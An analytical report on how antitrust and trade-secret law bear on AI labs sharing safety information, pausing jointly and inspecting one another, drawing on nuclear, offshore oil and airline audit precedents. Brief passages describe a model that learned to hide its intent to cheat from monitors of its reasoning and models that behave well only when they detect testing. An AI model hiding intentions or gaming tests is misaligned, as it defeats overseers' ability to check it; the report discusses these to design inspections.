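However, Article 101 allows an agreement that restricts competition if the companies can show that it brings real benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, goes no further than necessary and doesn't eliminate competition. The guidelines also favour standards that any company may help to write, can use on fair terms and is free to ignore. Those conditions would make it harder for the leading labs to shut out newcomers.

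Hua and Belfield examined fourteen proposed forms of cooperation before the guidelines were revised in 2023. Their advice to design each one carefully fits the current guidelines fairly well, because whether cooperation is lawful depends largely on exactly what the companies exchange.

### Five acts in order of legal risk

The ranking below applies to leading developers acting without a government order. It is a rough guide because small changes in an arrangement can greatly affect the risk.

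| Act | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a vulnerability | Low | The information is technical and helps rivals defend themselves |
| Testing a rival's public model | Low | The tester sees a product that is already on sale |
| Inspecting a rival's security | Moderate | The purpose is legitimate, but visitors may see costs or unreleased products |
| Seeing a rival's release schedule | High | It reveals how the rival will compete |
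| Agreeing to delay a release | Very high | It restricts output and may be illegal per se |

Sharing information about vulnerabilities has the most official support. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq suggests that reports of AI incidents, malicious uses and weaknesses in models could be treated similarly. The antitrust risk would rise if labs discussing a flaw also discussed whether to postpone their launches until they had fixed it.

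Testing a rival's public model is about as safe legally, because any customer can do it. The main danger is an agreement between the labs about the results. If two labs promised not to publish anything embarrassing about each other, they would be hiding information from customers who might otherwise switch.

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only publicly released ones. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests this caution may have been partly due to fear of regulators. Testing an unreleased model would be riskier because the tester would learn what its competitor was about to sell.

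An inspection of a rival's security does not restrict what either company sells, so a court would probably judge it by the rule of reason. Its legality would depend largely on what the inspectors saw. They do not need to know when the company will release a model or how many chips it has bought to check who can copy the model's weights. A clean team would reduce the risk further.

Sharing a release schedule is much harder to justify, because an inspector doesn't need to know the launch date to judge whether a lab's safeguards work. But Anthropic's promise to delay depends on knowing roughly when a rival will launch, which is the information competition lawyers would least want it to have.

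The risk of a joint delay depends on who decides. Felstead's 2025 paper compares four versions of Alaga and Schuett's plan for pausing when a model fails a safety test:

- If each lab decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
- If the labs sign a contract to pause together, the risk is considerable.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the labs have a better defence, but one lab's failed test still stops another lab's work.
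- If a law requires the pause, labs that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

### Proposed remedies

Felstead wants Congress to build on the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The Act guarantees that courts will judge joint research by the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss, instead of three times that amount, for partners that notify the government. Joint safety testing might already qualify. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so he proposes an amendment to allow time-limited pauses in response to specific dangers, reviewed through a transparent process.

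His other model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats or ways to defend against them. Some AI safety research may already fit its wording, but Felstead thinks Congress should add AI explicitly or pass a similar law. It would be prudent to make such a law permanent, because the 2015 Act lapsed on 30 September 2025 and Congress then revived it through short extensions, one of which ran until 30 September 2026. A lab that wants to rely on it now would first have to check that it is still in force.

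A business review letter would not require Congress to act. A company describes a plan to the Justice Department, which replies with its current view of whether it would challenge the plan. In 2000 the department cleared an electricity research group's plan to exchange information about cyber threats this way. The process can be quick. During the pandemic in 2020, the antitrust agencies said they would answer requests about public health projects within seven days. But a letter doesn't stop customers or states from suing.

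The agencies could also issue new guidelines. On 23 February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC asked for public comment on what should replace the ones they had withdrawn. Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance* lists AI and information sharing among the subjects the new guidance might cover. Felstead reports that several respondents asked the agencies to protect cooperation on AI safety.

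The agencies were still revising the guidelines on 1 July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). They seem not to have finished by mid-November, when antitrust experts were still asking for guidance. On 3 December the Justice Department issued a memo on how companies should control their use of AI (Smalley, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, 2026), which is a different subject from how competitors may cooperate.

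The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked experts whether AI firms need special protection to coordinate a slowdown. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance, according to its *The Bounds of Safety Cooperation* (2026). One warned that industries have often used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Another feared that Congress would write rules that new technology would soon make obsolete. The same expert objected even to letting the agencies weigh safety against competition, arguing that they lack the expertise and might go on to consider many other social and economic goals.

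These objections apply more strongly to an exemption for joint pauses than to a narrow one for technical warnings. Congress has already passed a narrow exemption for cyber threats. A law requiring labs to pause in specified circumstances would avoid the antitrust problem altogether and take the decision about when to pause away from the companies that might profit from it.

### A real bar or a convenient excuse

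The labs have reason to fear lawsuits. Subscribers sued six days after Amodei published his essay. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*), but the judge refused to let it leave, Mathur-Ashton reported on 16 November (2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision did not settle whether the companies had made an illegal agreement.

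The subscribers may find it hard to prove that the alleged slowdown harmed them. Legal 500 describes a separate case in which a judge dismissed consumers' claims against Google because they had no evidence that they would otherwise have had better search engines. AI subscribers would similarly need to show that better models would have arrived sooner. Even so, the companies could spend years and a lot of money defending themselves.

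Federal officials have also sent mixed signals. In April the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said that his team monitored information sharing in AI, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). A cautious lawyer could reasonably take that as a warning. But his successor, Stanley Woodward, said in September that existing law could accommodate coordination on safety and that any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting.

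Woodward said on 17 September that no lab had asked for an antitrust waiver, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Amodei wanted the government to issue a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety, but Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. The law had evidently not stopped the labs from talking, since OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, had said on 15 September that the company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

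Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. A coordinated slowdown is the part of their plans for which they have the strongest legal reason to seek an exemption, but it is also the part that would most protect them from competition.

Antitrust law is a real obstacle to joint delays and shared release plans, and there are good reasons to keep it. It is a much weaker excuse for refusing to warn a rival about a vulnerability or to test a rival's public model. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests.

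A security inspection is a closer case, but a lab's stronger motive for refusing one would usually be to keep a competitor's engineers away from its systems. If its lawyers object on antitrust grounds, they can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on the proposed visit.

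## Has peer inspection worked between firms that compete?

The utilities that founded INPO in 1979 had much less reason than AI labs to keep one another's engineers out. Most sold electricity in their own territory, at prices that regulators set to cover their costs. If a visiting engineer learned how another utility ran its reactor more cheaply, her employer couldn't use that knowledge to take the other utility's customers. A sceptic could fairly object that INPO's success doesn't show whether peer inspection would work between companies with valuable trade secrets.

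Nuclear power is one test of this objection, because many American plants began to compete about twenty years after INPO's founding. Offshore oil companies, which had always competed, considered copying INPO after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Airlines used to audit one another, but a third party now does much of that work.

### Nuclear plants after the markets opened

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, utilities sold about half of America's commercial reactors to independent companies, which had to sell their electricity at fluctuating wholesale prices. Some policymakers feared the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

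Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this using difference-in-differences. She measured how safety changed at the reactors that were sold, then subtracted the change at those that weren't. If fires fell by 30 per cent at the first group and by 20 per cent at the second, for example, she would attribute only the extra 10 percentage points to the sales. This removes the effect of nationwide trends, provided safety would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the sales.

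In a summary of her research, Hausman (2014) reports that the sold plants had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer unplanned power changes of the kind that indicate a malfunction, and that their workers received less radiation. Such events are rare, so her estimates are imprecise, and she concludes only that safety did not get worse and may have improved. The plants also ran more. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, whose work she cites, found that the same sales raised generation by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

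Hausman's explanation is that accidents became more expensive for the owners. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor shuts down for a day when the market price is $40 per megawatt-hour, the owner loses $960,000 in sales and saves little, because a reactor costs about the same whether or not it is running. A regulated utility could often pass such costs on to its customers.

She notes that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe, so she had to assume that it rises and falls with smaller incidents. She also cautions that her explanation depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and that an owner who expects to shut a plant for good may stop paying for repairs.

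The study doesn't show whether competing operators stayed honest with one another, because Hausman measured what happened at the plants, not what their staff told INPO's visitors. A plant could have become safer even if its staff told peers less.

The evidence on candour is mostly anecdotal. Jim von Suskil was vice president for nuclear oversight at NRG Energy, an independent power producer that might have had something to hide. He said in 2010 that chief executives at INPO's meetings were "really challenged by their peers" about their decisions and results, according to Claims Journal. Exelon lent Entergy a specialist in 2006, also after the markets had opened. But people who are proud of a system tell stories like these, and they don't publicise what they left out.

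Competition between nuclear plants is also fairly weak. Their electricity is identical, and Hausman describes their competitors as fossil-fuel plants, which cost more to run. A reactor can usually sell all it produces, so its owner loses very little if another company's reactor runs better. An owner might want to hide when a large plant will be offline, since other sellers could use that to raise their prices, but INPO doesn't need to share those dates with them.

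INPO survived the arrival of competition, which counts against the claim that it could work only among monopolies. But its members did not face the kind of competition in which one firm's good idea could ruin another firm.

### What the oil industry built instead

On 20 April 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The National Commission that investigated the disaster considered an oil-industry version of INPO in *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its 2011 report, and identified three obstacles to creating one.

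The first was proprietary technology. Offshore drilling methods vary more than reactor designs and keep changing. Michael Bromwich, who ran the federal agency overseeing offshore drilling, warned that inspections might reveal confidential technical information. Rex Tillerson, ExxonMobil's chief executive, was less worried, telling the commission that "safety is not proprietary." But even he seemed to doubt that every part of INPO would suit an industry that was always moving to new places and adopting new equipment.

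Oil executives also worried about antitrust law. They wanted assurances that nobody would later use their joint safety work as evidence of an illegal agreement. According to a comment in the trade magazine Oil & Gas Journal, this is less of a problem for regulated utilities.

The industry was also fragmented among global oil companies, small independent producers and many contractors. On the Deepwater Horizon, BP was in charge of the well, Transocean supplied most of the crew, and Halliburton prepared the cement. But the commission pointed out that nuclear utilities had also kept to themselves before Three Mile Island. Fragmentation may partly result from the lack of a body like INPO.

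The commission thought the industry could overcome these obstacles. It recommended a safety institute staffed by its own auditors and by experts on loan from oil companies, with rules to protect proprietary information. Companies could report their scores to their boards and insurers. The government owned the oil, so it could make membership a condition of drilling. The commission also insisted that the institute be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main lobbying group. API already wrote safety standards, but one industry representative said they had come to express the "lowest common denominator".

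The details of the accident suggest that inspectors could have learned a good deal without seeing any secrets. Halliburton's cement had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests, and its managers let the job go ahead, apparently without first confirming a passing result. An inspector would only have needed to ask whether crews waited for a passing test before pumping the cement, and could have done so without learning the recipe, which a competitor might have wanted.

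Transocean had commissioned a review of safety on the rig a few weeks earlier. About 46 per cent of the crew members surveyed felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The reviewers needed no knowledge of drilling technology to find this out. Less encouragingly, they still judged the rig "relatively strong" in many core aspects of safety management.

API founded the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 and kept it within API, against the commission's advice. The Center collects incident data from its members and circulates lessons. Unlike INPO, it does not send teams of competitors to carry out inspections, and it does not grade companies. It accredits outside firms to audit companies' safety management systems. A 2013 federal rule made independent audits compulsory for offshore operators. An accredited outsider must lead the audit, though the operator's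 staff may join the team. The regulator receives the report.

It is hard to tell whether the Center has made drilling safer. Its figures come from its own members, and the government tightened its rules over the same period. Serious accidents are also too rare to show quickly whether safety has improved. The commission counted 79 losses of well control in the Gulf between 1996 and 2009, or fewer than six a year across the whole industry.

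The oil companies found it easier to cooperate on spill response. By July 2010, four of the largest had committed $1 billion to a shared company that would keep equipment ready to contain the next blowout. Sharing a containment system reveals very little about how each company finds or drills for oil.

### How airlines stopped auditing each other so often

Airlines compete for passengers but also sell seats on one another's planes, an arrangement called code-sharing. An airline whose customers fly on a partner's plane has good reason to check the partner's safety, and airlines used to do this by auditing one another. Ten airlines would need 90 audits to all check each other this way, but only ten if each had one audit and shared the report.

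The International Air Transport Association (IATA), a trade body, created the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) in the early 2000s so that airlines could share audit results instead of each inspecting its partners. IATA reports that this sharing has avoided more than 6,400 redundant audits. IOSA has not replaced every inspection between partners, however. *Delving into IOSA* (Rosenkrans, 2011) quotes a United Airlines executive who said that United still audited its partners itself in the years between IOSA audits. A British Airways manager said his airline might never need to audit an IOSA-registered partner.

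When Rosenkrans wrote, an airline chose its auditor from eight accredited firms, whose staff could also advise it on preparing for the audit. American audit firms' peer reviews had shown the danger of letting a company choose its inspector. Under IATA's *IOSA Program Manual (IPM)* (2024), only IATA conducts the audits. An auditor may not take part if, in the past two years, she has advised the airline on matters the audit covers, or if she has a financial interest in the airline or a close relative connected with it.

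IATA finds experts without asking airlines to lend whole teams. It recruits flight operations auditors who have spent five of the past ten years as pilots of large aircraft, and asks them to be available for at least three audits a year. An AI inspection body could recruit a similar pool of part-time experts, although their knowledge would go out of date faster.

A normal audit takes at least 30 auditor-days. The auditors read manuals and records, interview staff, and watch crews at work, including in a flight simulator. A new applicant has 12 months after the visit to fix every failure to meet a standard. An airline that is already registered must normally do so before its registration expires, or IATA will remove it from the registry. An airline that is removed loses its IATA membership, and possibly some partners. United, for instance, required every airline that flew under its brand to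 be registered.

The public can see which airlines are on the registry, but each report belongs to the airline. To read it, a prospective partner needs the airline's permission and must sign a non-disclosure agreement with IATA. Regulators normally need permission too, though national law may require an airline to give its own regulator a copy. IATA also refuses access to anyone whose legal obligations could make the report public. Airlines seem to agree to most requests, because a partner that can't see the report may not want the partnership.

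This arrangement failed to get a warning to the regulator about Colgan Air, an American regional airline. IOSA and US Department of Defense auditors had both found that Colgan's system for checking its own work was ineffective. The airline completed a plan to correct its IOSA findings in September 2007 and was on the registry. In February 2009 one of its planes crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. Investigators were concerned that a better internal system might have caught problems with pilots' training records. The government inspector responsible for Colgan knew about the audits but had no copies, and believed the IOSA findings were minor.

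### What the accident rates can show

Airlines on the registry have lower accident rates. IATA (2023) put their rate since 2005 at 1.40 accidents per million flights, compared with 3.49 for other airlines. IATA (2026) reports rates of 0.98 and 2.55 for 2025 and treats the long-running gap as evidence that the audits improve safety.

The gap could also arise because safer airlines are more likely to register. Suppose five careful airlines each have one accident per million flights and five careless ones each have three. If only the careful airlines pass the audit, registered airlines will have a third of the accident rate of the others, even if the audit has made no airline safer.

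Such selection seems to happen. One auditor told Rosenkrans that his firm had made many preparatory visits to airlines that never came back for the real audit. One airline had more than 200 findings and failed to fix them in time. Some operators could not register because their aircraft lacked the required equipment. Registered airlines may also come from richer countries with stricter regulators. A better study would follow the same airlines before and after their first audit, or compare those that barely passed with those that barely failed, but IATA's figures include neither comparison.

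The audits probably do some good, because airlines have to correct the faults that auditors find, and few would have found all of them alone. In 2025 IATA's newer audits, which concentrate on each airline's main risks, found twice as many failures on average as the older type, even though they checked fewer standards. The older audits may therefore have missed many faults.

Even if audits did not make any airline safer, they would help airlines avoid careless partners. This benefit would matter less in AI, because a business that refuses to buy from a careless developer can still be harmed if that developer's agents escape from a test.

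### The three industries compared

| | Nuclear plants (INPO) | Offshore oil (Center for Offshore Safety) | Airlines (IOSA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do members compete? | Very little in 1979, more since many plants began selling at market prices | Yes | Yes, though many are also partners |
| Is the inspected practice a source of advantage? | Slightly: a well-run plant earns more, but takes little from other members | Sometimes, where an audit touches drilling technology | Rarely |
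| Who inspects? | INPO's staff and people from other operators | Accredited outsiders, sometimes with the company's own staff | IATA's auditors |
| Who sees the result? | The company; other chief executives and the insurer see the grade | The company and the regulator | The airline and those it approves; the public sees only the registry |
| What follows a bad one? | Pressure from peers, extra visits and dearer insurance | Required corrections and possible penalties | A deadline to correct faults, then removal |

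Of the three industries, only nuclear power, where members have the least to lose by opening up to one another, regularly puts competitors' staff on the inspection team. Three industries are too few to establish a rule, and airlines also shared one auditor to save money. But the pattern suggests that a neutral inspector is a better choice than a rival when competition is strong.

### Competing on the thing inspected

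Companies can compete fiercely and still inspect one another. Airlines compete on fares and routes, but an airline that learns how a rival trains its mechanics can't use this to fill more seats. Giovanni Bisignani, then IATA's chief executive, exaggerated when he said in 2010 that "there is no competition when it comes to protecting our passengers," since safety costs money and an airline that achieves it more cheaply can charge less. Still, companies can usually let rivals inspect a practice if copying it would make the rivals safer without making their product much better.

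By this test, most of an AI developer's security work resembles airline maintenance. If OpenAI copied Anthropic's rules for access to model weights or for closing former employees' accounts, its models would be harder to steal but no more capable. A developer may still fear that a visitor will help someone break in, but that risk applies to any outside visitor, not only one from a rival, and calls for careful vetting.

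Emergency procedures also give a developer little advantage over its rivals. Every developer needs to know who can stop a dangerous agent and how quickly, but being able to stop one faster does not win customers. A well-sealed test environment does not win customers either, although the tasks inside it may be valuable if the developer also uses them for training.

When inspecting how a developer monitors internal deployment, a rival can check whether staff respond to alerts without learning anything valuable to a competitor. Reading the logs behind those alerts could reveal trade secrets, because the logs also record research.

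Internal evaluations are harder to open to a rival, at least before release. A test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack also reveals how well it writes and uses software, abilities the developer hopes to sell. The methods for getting the model's best performance on a dangerous task may work equally well on a profitable one. After release, the results are less sensitive because competitors can test the model themselves.

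Rivals can test how well a public model's filter blocks dangerous requests, but the method for blocking them cheaply without refusing harmless requests is a commercial advantage, which gives the developer a reason to keep it secret.

Training methods are commercially sensitive, including many that developers use to make models safer. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and more useful, so a rival that learned the method could sell a better product. In contrast, maintaining an airline's engines well doesn't make its seats more comfortable. AI developers' release dates and spending on computing power are as sensitive as their training methods.

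## Which trade secrets an inspection would expose

If a rival's inspector has agreed to keep a trade secret confidential, a developer can show it to them without losing its legal right to the secret, but enforcing that agreement afterwards is much harder.

### What American law protects

The main federal trade secret law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, covers almost any business or technical information, even if nobody has written it down. *§1839. Definitions* (2021), in the United States Code, counts information as a trade secret only if it has economic value, its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and people who could profit from it can't readily discover it by proper means.

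A person breaks trade secret law by acquiring a secret through improper means, such as theft or bribery, or by using a secret she had a duty to protect. Reverse engineering and independent discovery are lawful. If an OpenAI engineer learned a training method while inspecting Anthropic and then used it at work, Anthropic could sue her, and also OpenAI if the company had reason to know where the method came from. If her colleagues discovered the method without her help, Anthropic would have no claim.

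A confidentiality agreement obliges the visitor to keep the host's secrets and is also evidence that the host took reasonable measures to protect them. In a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court noted that owners lose their right to a secret if they reveal it to people who have no obligation to protect it.

A small mistake in using a confidentiality agreement can forfeit a secret's legal protection. Convolve described its disk-drive technology to Compaq and Seagate under an agreement that required it to confirm oral disclosures in writing within 20 days. It did not, and in 2013 a federal appeals court held that it had lost protection for what it had said. An AI inspection would rely heavily on interviews, so the agreement should cover everything visitors hear, without requiring written confirmation. It should also have no end date, because some courts have refused to protect secrets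 after the agreement covering them expired.

The United States Code's *§ 1836. Civil proceedings* lets the owner of a trade secret recover its own losses and the gains of whoever misused the secret. If the misuse was wilful and malicious, a court can add up to twice that amount, so $10 million in damages could become $30 million. A court can also forbid further use of the secret, but it can't stop someone from taking a new job. Any conditions it puts on the job must be based on evidence of threatened misuse and "not merely on the information the person knows".

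### Why a rival's promise is weak comfort

A court can't seize what an engineer remembers from an inspection, although in extraordinary cases it can order the seizure of a stolen laptop without warning its owner. Even an honest visitor would find it hard not to use some of what she had learned. Suppose she discovers that the host spent three months on a training method and abandoned it. If a colleague later proposes the same method, she could save her employer three months just by looking doubtful, and nothing in her employer's code would show that she had used the host's secret.

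Outright copying is also hard to prove. In Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, the lawyer Sarah Tishler explains that owners of trade secrets usually rely on signs visible from outside. The software company Autodesk could show that a competitor's program had the same peculiar bugs as its own. WeRide, which makes self-driving cars, won an early court order against a start-up founded by its former chief executive. WeRide's expert testified that the start-up couldn't have independently developed the driving abilities it demonstrated only ten weeks after another employee left WeRide.

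Such signs are much less useful in frontier AI. Every leading lab regularly releases models with new abilities, so a sudden improvement is weak evidence of theft. A stolen training method also leaves no obvious mark on the finished model, whose workings even its developers don't fully understand. The best evidence would be in the rival's internal records, which the trade secret's owner usually can't see until a judge has let the case proceed.

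Staff also change employers. In many American states, a company can argue that a former employee's new job will inevitably lead her to use its secrets. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, rejects that argument and generally refuses to enforce noncompete agreements. A lab could promise to keep its inspector away from competing research for a year, as clean team agreements require. If she resigned after a month and joined a third lab in California, the host would have trouble enforcing the restriction.

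### xAI v. OpenAI

The best-known trade secret dispute between frontier developers began in the summer of 2025, when eight engineers and executives left xAI, now known as SpaceXAI, for OpenAI. xAI alleged that one of them, Xuechen Li, had uploaded xAI's entire source code to a personal cloud account. xAI obtained a court order barring Li from working at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed that its confidential information was deleted, and OpenAI withdrew his job offer.

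xAI sued OpenAI itself in September 2025. OpenAI replied in its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI acquired, used or even knew about the secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as Brittain (2026) reported in *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now*. xAI's early victory over Li had hurt this case, Tishler points out, because he never started at OpenAI and so could not have used anything there.

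xAI asked for six months to gather more facts. Lin refused, saying that it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). Its next complaint drew on a presentation that Li had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. On 15 June Lin dismissed the case for good. She found that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* adds that, in her view, xAI had at most described the passive receipt of information, which the Act does not prohibit.

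xAI has appealed, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), and the appeals court had apparently not ruled by early December. On 30 September Lin refused to make xAI pay $1 million of OpenAI's legal fees, because its claims, though unsuccessful, weren't "objectively specious", according to Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*.

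A lab that hosted a peer inspection would start with a stronger trade secret case than xAI had. It would have a contract with the rival and a record of what each visitor saw, so it wouldn't need to show that the rival had persuaded anyone to steal. But it would still have to prove that the rival used the information, a question the court never reached in xAI's case.

The lab that sends the inspectors also risks being suspected of theft if it later releases something similar to what they saw. It will need good records to show that it developed the idea independently. OpenAI's request for fees suggests that even a case dismissed early can cost more than $1 million to defend.

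Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed in July, makes the kind of allegation that xAI's suit lacked. According to The Next Web, Apple claims that OpenAI's chief hardware officer told Apple employees to bring designs and prototypes to their job interviews. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case as speculation (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Fights To Toss Apple's 'Rotten' Trade Secret Theft Suit*).

### What an inspector would ask for

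xAI's complaint gives some idea of what a developer considers secret. Beck Reed Riden's summary includes the source code of its Grok model, the design of its computing clusters, the cabling and cooling of its data centres, product plans and suppliers' prices. A safety inspector could ignore most of this. But xAI also listed its "proprietary safety tuning protocols", which she might well want to see.

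xAI described its security in the same complaint to prove that it had taken reasonable measures. It limited access to Grok's code to a small group, required multi-factor authentication and watched for unusual downloads. An inspector would want to check exactly these controls, and xAI was evidently willing to describe them to a court in general terms.

Evaluation results are among the most useful things a lab can show an inspector, and they are sensitive mainly before the model is released. An inspector who knows that an unreleased model can complete 70 per cent of a set of difficult hacking tasks can judge whether the lab's safeguards are adequate.

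An inspector needs to see some test questions to know whether a low score means anything, but she doesn't need them all. If one question in ten is faulty, a random sample of 20 has about an 88 per cent chance of including at least one faulty question. A rival with the full set could train its own models on it, which would make the test worthless for checking those models.

An inspector can learn from safeguard designs how a filter is supposed to work, but she can learn more about whether it works by trying to get past it. Rivals would mainly want to know how the lab keeps the filter's running costs low.

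Monitoring logs are harder to replace, since they record what the models did and how staff responded. The host could redact research details from them, but it might also redact something embarrassing. The inspector should therefore choose the entries at random, and a neutral person should compare the redacted versions with the originals.

The documents describing training data and reward design are the most commercially sensitive on the list. The reward is the score used during training to determine which behaviour a model learns to repeat. An inspector sometimes has good reason to ask about it. In 2025, OpenAI researchers found that when they penalised a model for thinking about cheating in its written reasoning, it learned to hide the intention and often cheated anyway. An inspector would want to know whether a lab had trained its model this way, because the model's written reasoning might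 then be misleading. She could ask about this without seeing the rest of the reward design.

Checkpoints let an inspector find out when a dangerous behaviour first appeared in training. She can test them through a restricted interface on the host's premises, without copying them. The host should still limit how many of the model's answers she can take away, because a rival could train its own model on them.

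An inspector can do without release plans, because the host can promise to complete a test before releasing the model without giving a date.

The ratings below are the author's own analysis and assume that the inspector works for a close competitor.

| Item | Help to an inspector | Help to a rival | Harm if criminals or spies get it | Less revealing check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | High | Moderate before release, low after | Low | Say only whether the model crossed a danger threshold |
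| Test questions | Moderate | Moderate | High for weapons, otherwise low | Read a random sample on site |
| Safeguard designs | Moderate | Moderate | High | Try to get past the safeguard |
| Monitoring logs | High | High | Moderate | Examine random alerts with research details hidden |
| Training data and reward design | Moderate | Very high | Moderate | Ask specific questions about risky practices |
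| Checkpoints | High | Very high | Very high | Test them through a restricted interface |
| Security architecture | High | Low | Very high | Watch unauthorised attempts fail |
| Release plans | Low | High | Low | Promise to finish tests before release |

Most checks that expose fewer trade secrets also give the inspector less certainty. Cryptographic methods might eventually reduce that loss of certainty by letting a lab prove some claims without showing the data behind them.

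### Secrets that are dangerous in anyone's hands

A neutral inspector removes much of the risk of sharing release plans, because she has no competing product to schedule around them. Model weights would still be at risk, since criminals who broke into her laptop could steal a copy stored there, whoever employed her. Contracts offer little protection against such theft, because a foreign intelligence service won't honor a confidentiality agreement.

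The same applies to detailed maps of a lab's defences, ways to defeat a safeguard that the lab hasn't yet fixed, and answers to test questions about biological weapons. Each additional inspector, however trustworthy, is another person who could make a mistake or be blackmailed. The host should let as few people as possible see this material, and should not let them take any of it away.

Visitors can still inspect a lab's security. For example, they can watch an employee try to copy a protected file without seeing how the lab built the system meant to stop her. If the system fails, the lab should fix the fault before telling other companies about it.

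Labs could still use security as an excuse to hide embarrassing facts from inspectors. A lab can reasonably hide where a security monitor is located, but not that nobody checks its alerts at weekends. An independent security specialist could review the disputed material and decide whether the lab's security concern was genuine.

### Can labs separate safety from capability?

Several published methods suggest that the knowledge that makes a model safer is often the same knowledge that makes it more capable. Labs could inspect one another much more freely without this overlap.

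In 2022 OpenAI used people's ratings of answers to train GPT-3 to follow instructions, partly to make it more truthful and less toxic. People preferred answers from a version trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original, which had 175 billion. The method became the basis for ChatGPT.

In 2023 OpenAI published research on judging every step of a mathematical solution instead of only the final answer. The company presented this as good for safety because it rewards reasoning that people can approve. Judging every step also worked better for choosing among a model's attempted solutions. It selected a correct answer for 78 per cent of a set of hard problems, compared with 72 per cent for judging only the final answer.

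Other safety methods offer little commercial benefit. In early 2025 Anthropic published a system that uses separate models to screen conversations for help with weapons. In automated tests, the screens cut the success rate of attempts to defeat the safeguards from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. They also raised computing costs by about 24 per cent and slightly increased refusals of harmless requests. A competitor that copied them would make its product safer but more expensive to run.

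OpenAI's finding that models can learn to hide their intentions is also easy to share. Other labs can use it to avoid a mistake without learning how to train a better model. OpenAI published the finding, which suggests the company saw little commercial reason to keep it secret.

It therefore seems possible to separate warnings about failures, and controls around a model, from much of the knowledge that makes the model better. Methods that change how the model itself behaves are much harder to separate from that knowledge. Inspectors can partly avoid this problem by testing the model instead of studying how the lab trained it.

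Testing a model's behaviour may become a less satisfactory form of inspection as models improve. If a model detects that it is being tested, good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. An inspector would then have a stronger reason to ask how the lab trained the model, which is what the lab most wants to hide.

### When secrecy becomes an excuse

Commercial and safety reasons for secrecy are hard to tell apart. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety, and readers couldn't tell how much each reason had mattered.

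California now requires developers to explain some of their omissions. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), developers of the most powerful models must publish a report when they release one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. But they must describe the kind of information they redacted and explain why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

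This is better than an unexplained redaction, but it is hard to show whether any developer has abused the rule, because the developer decides what it needs to remove and the public can't see the original. A developer may not need to redact much, because the law calls for summaries. If it leaves an awkward detail out of a summary, it has no redaction to explain.

California receives more information from large developers than the public does. These developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, usually every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The office must limit access to officials who need the information, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests. Officials may share reports of serious incidents with other agencies, but must first consider the risk to trade secrets, as Goodwin's *California Moves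 to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains.

Martinez (2025) points out that the right to redact applies only to published documents, and that developers also hold confidential information from other companies. The same difficulty would arise in a peer inspection, where Anthropic could agree to show its own files but might need a data supplier's permission to show the supplier's.

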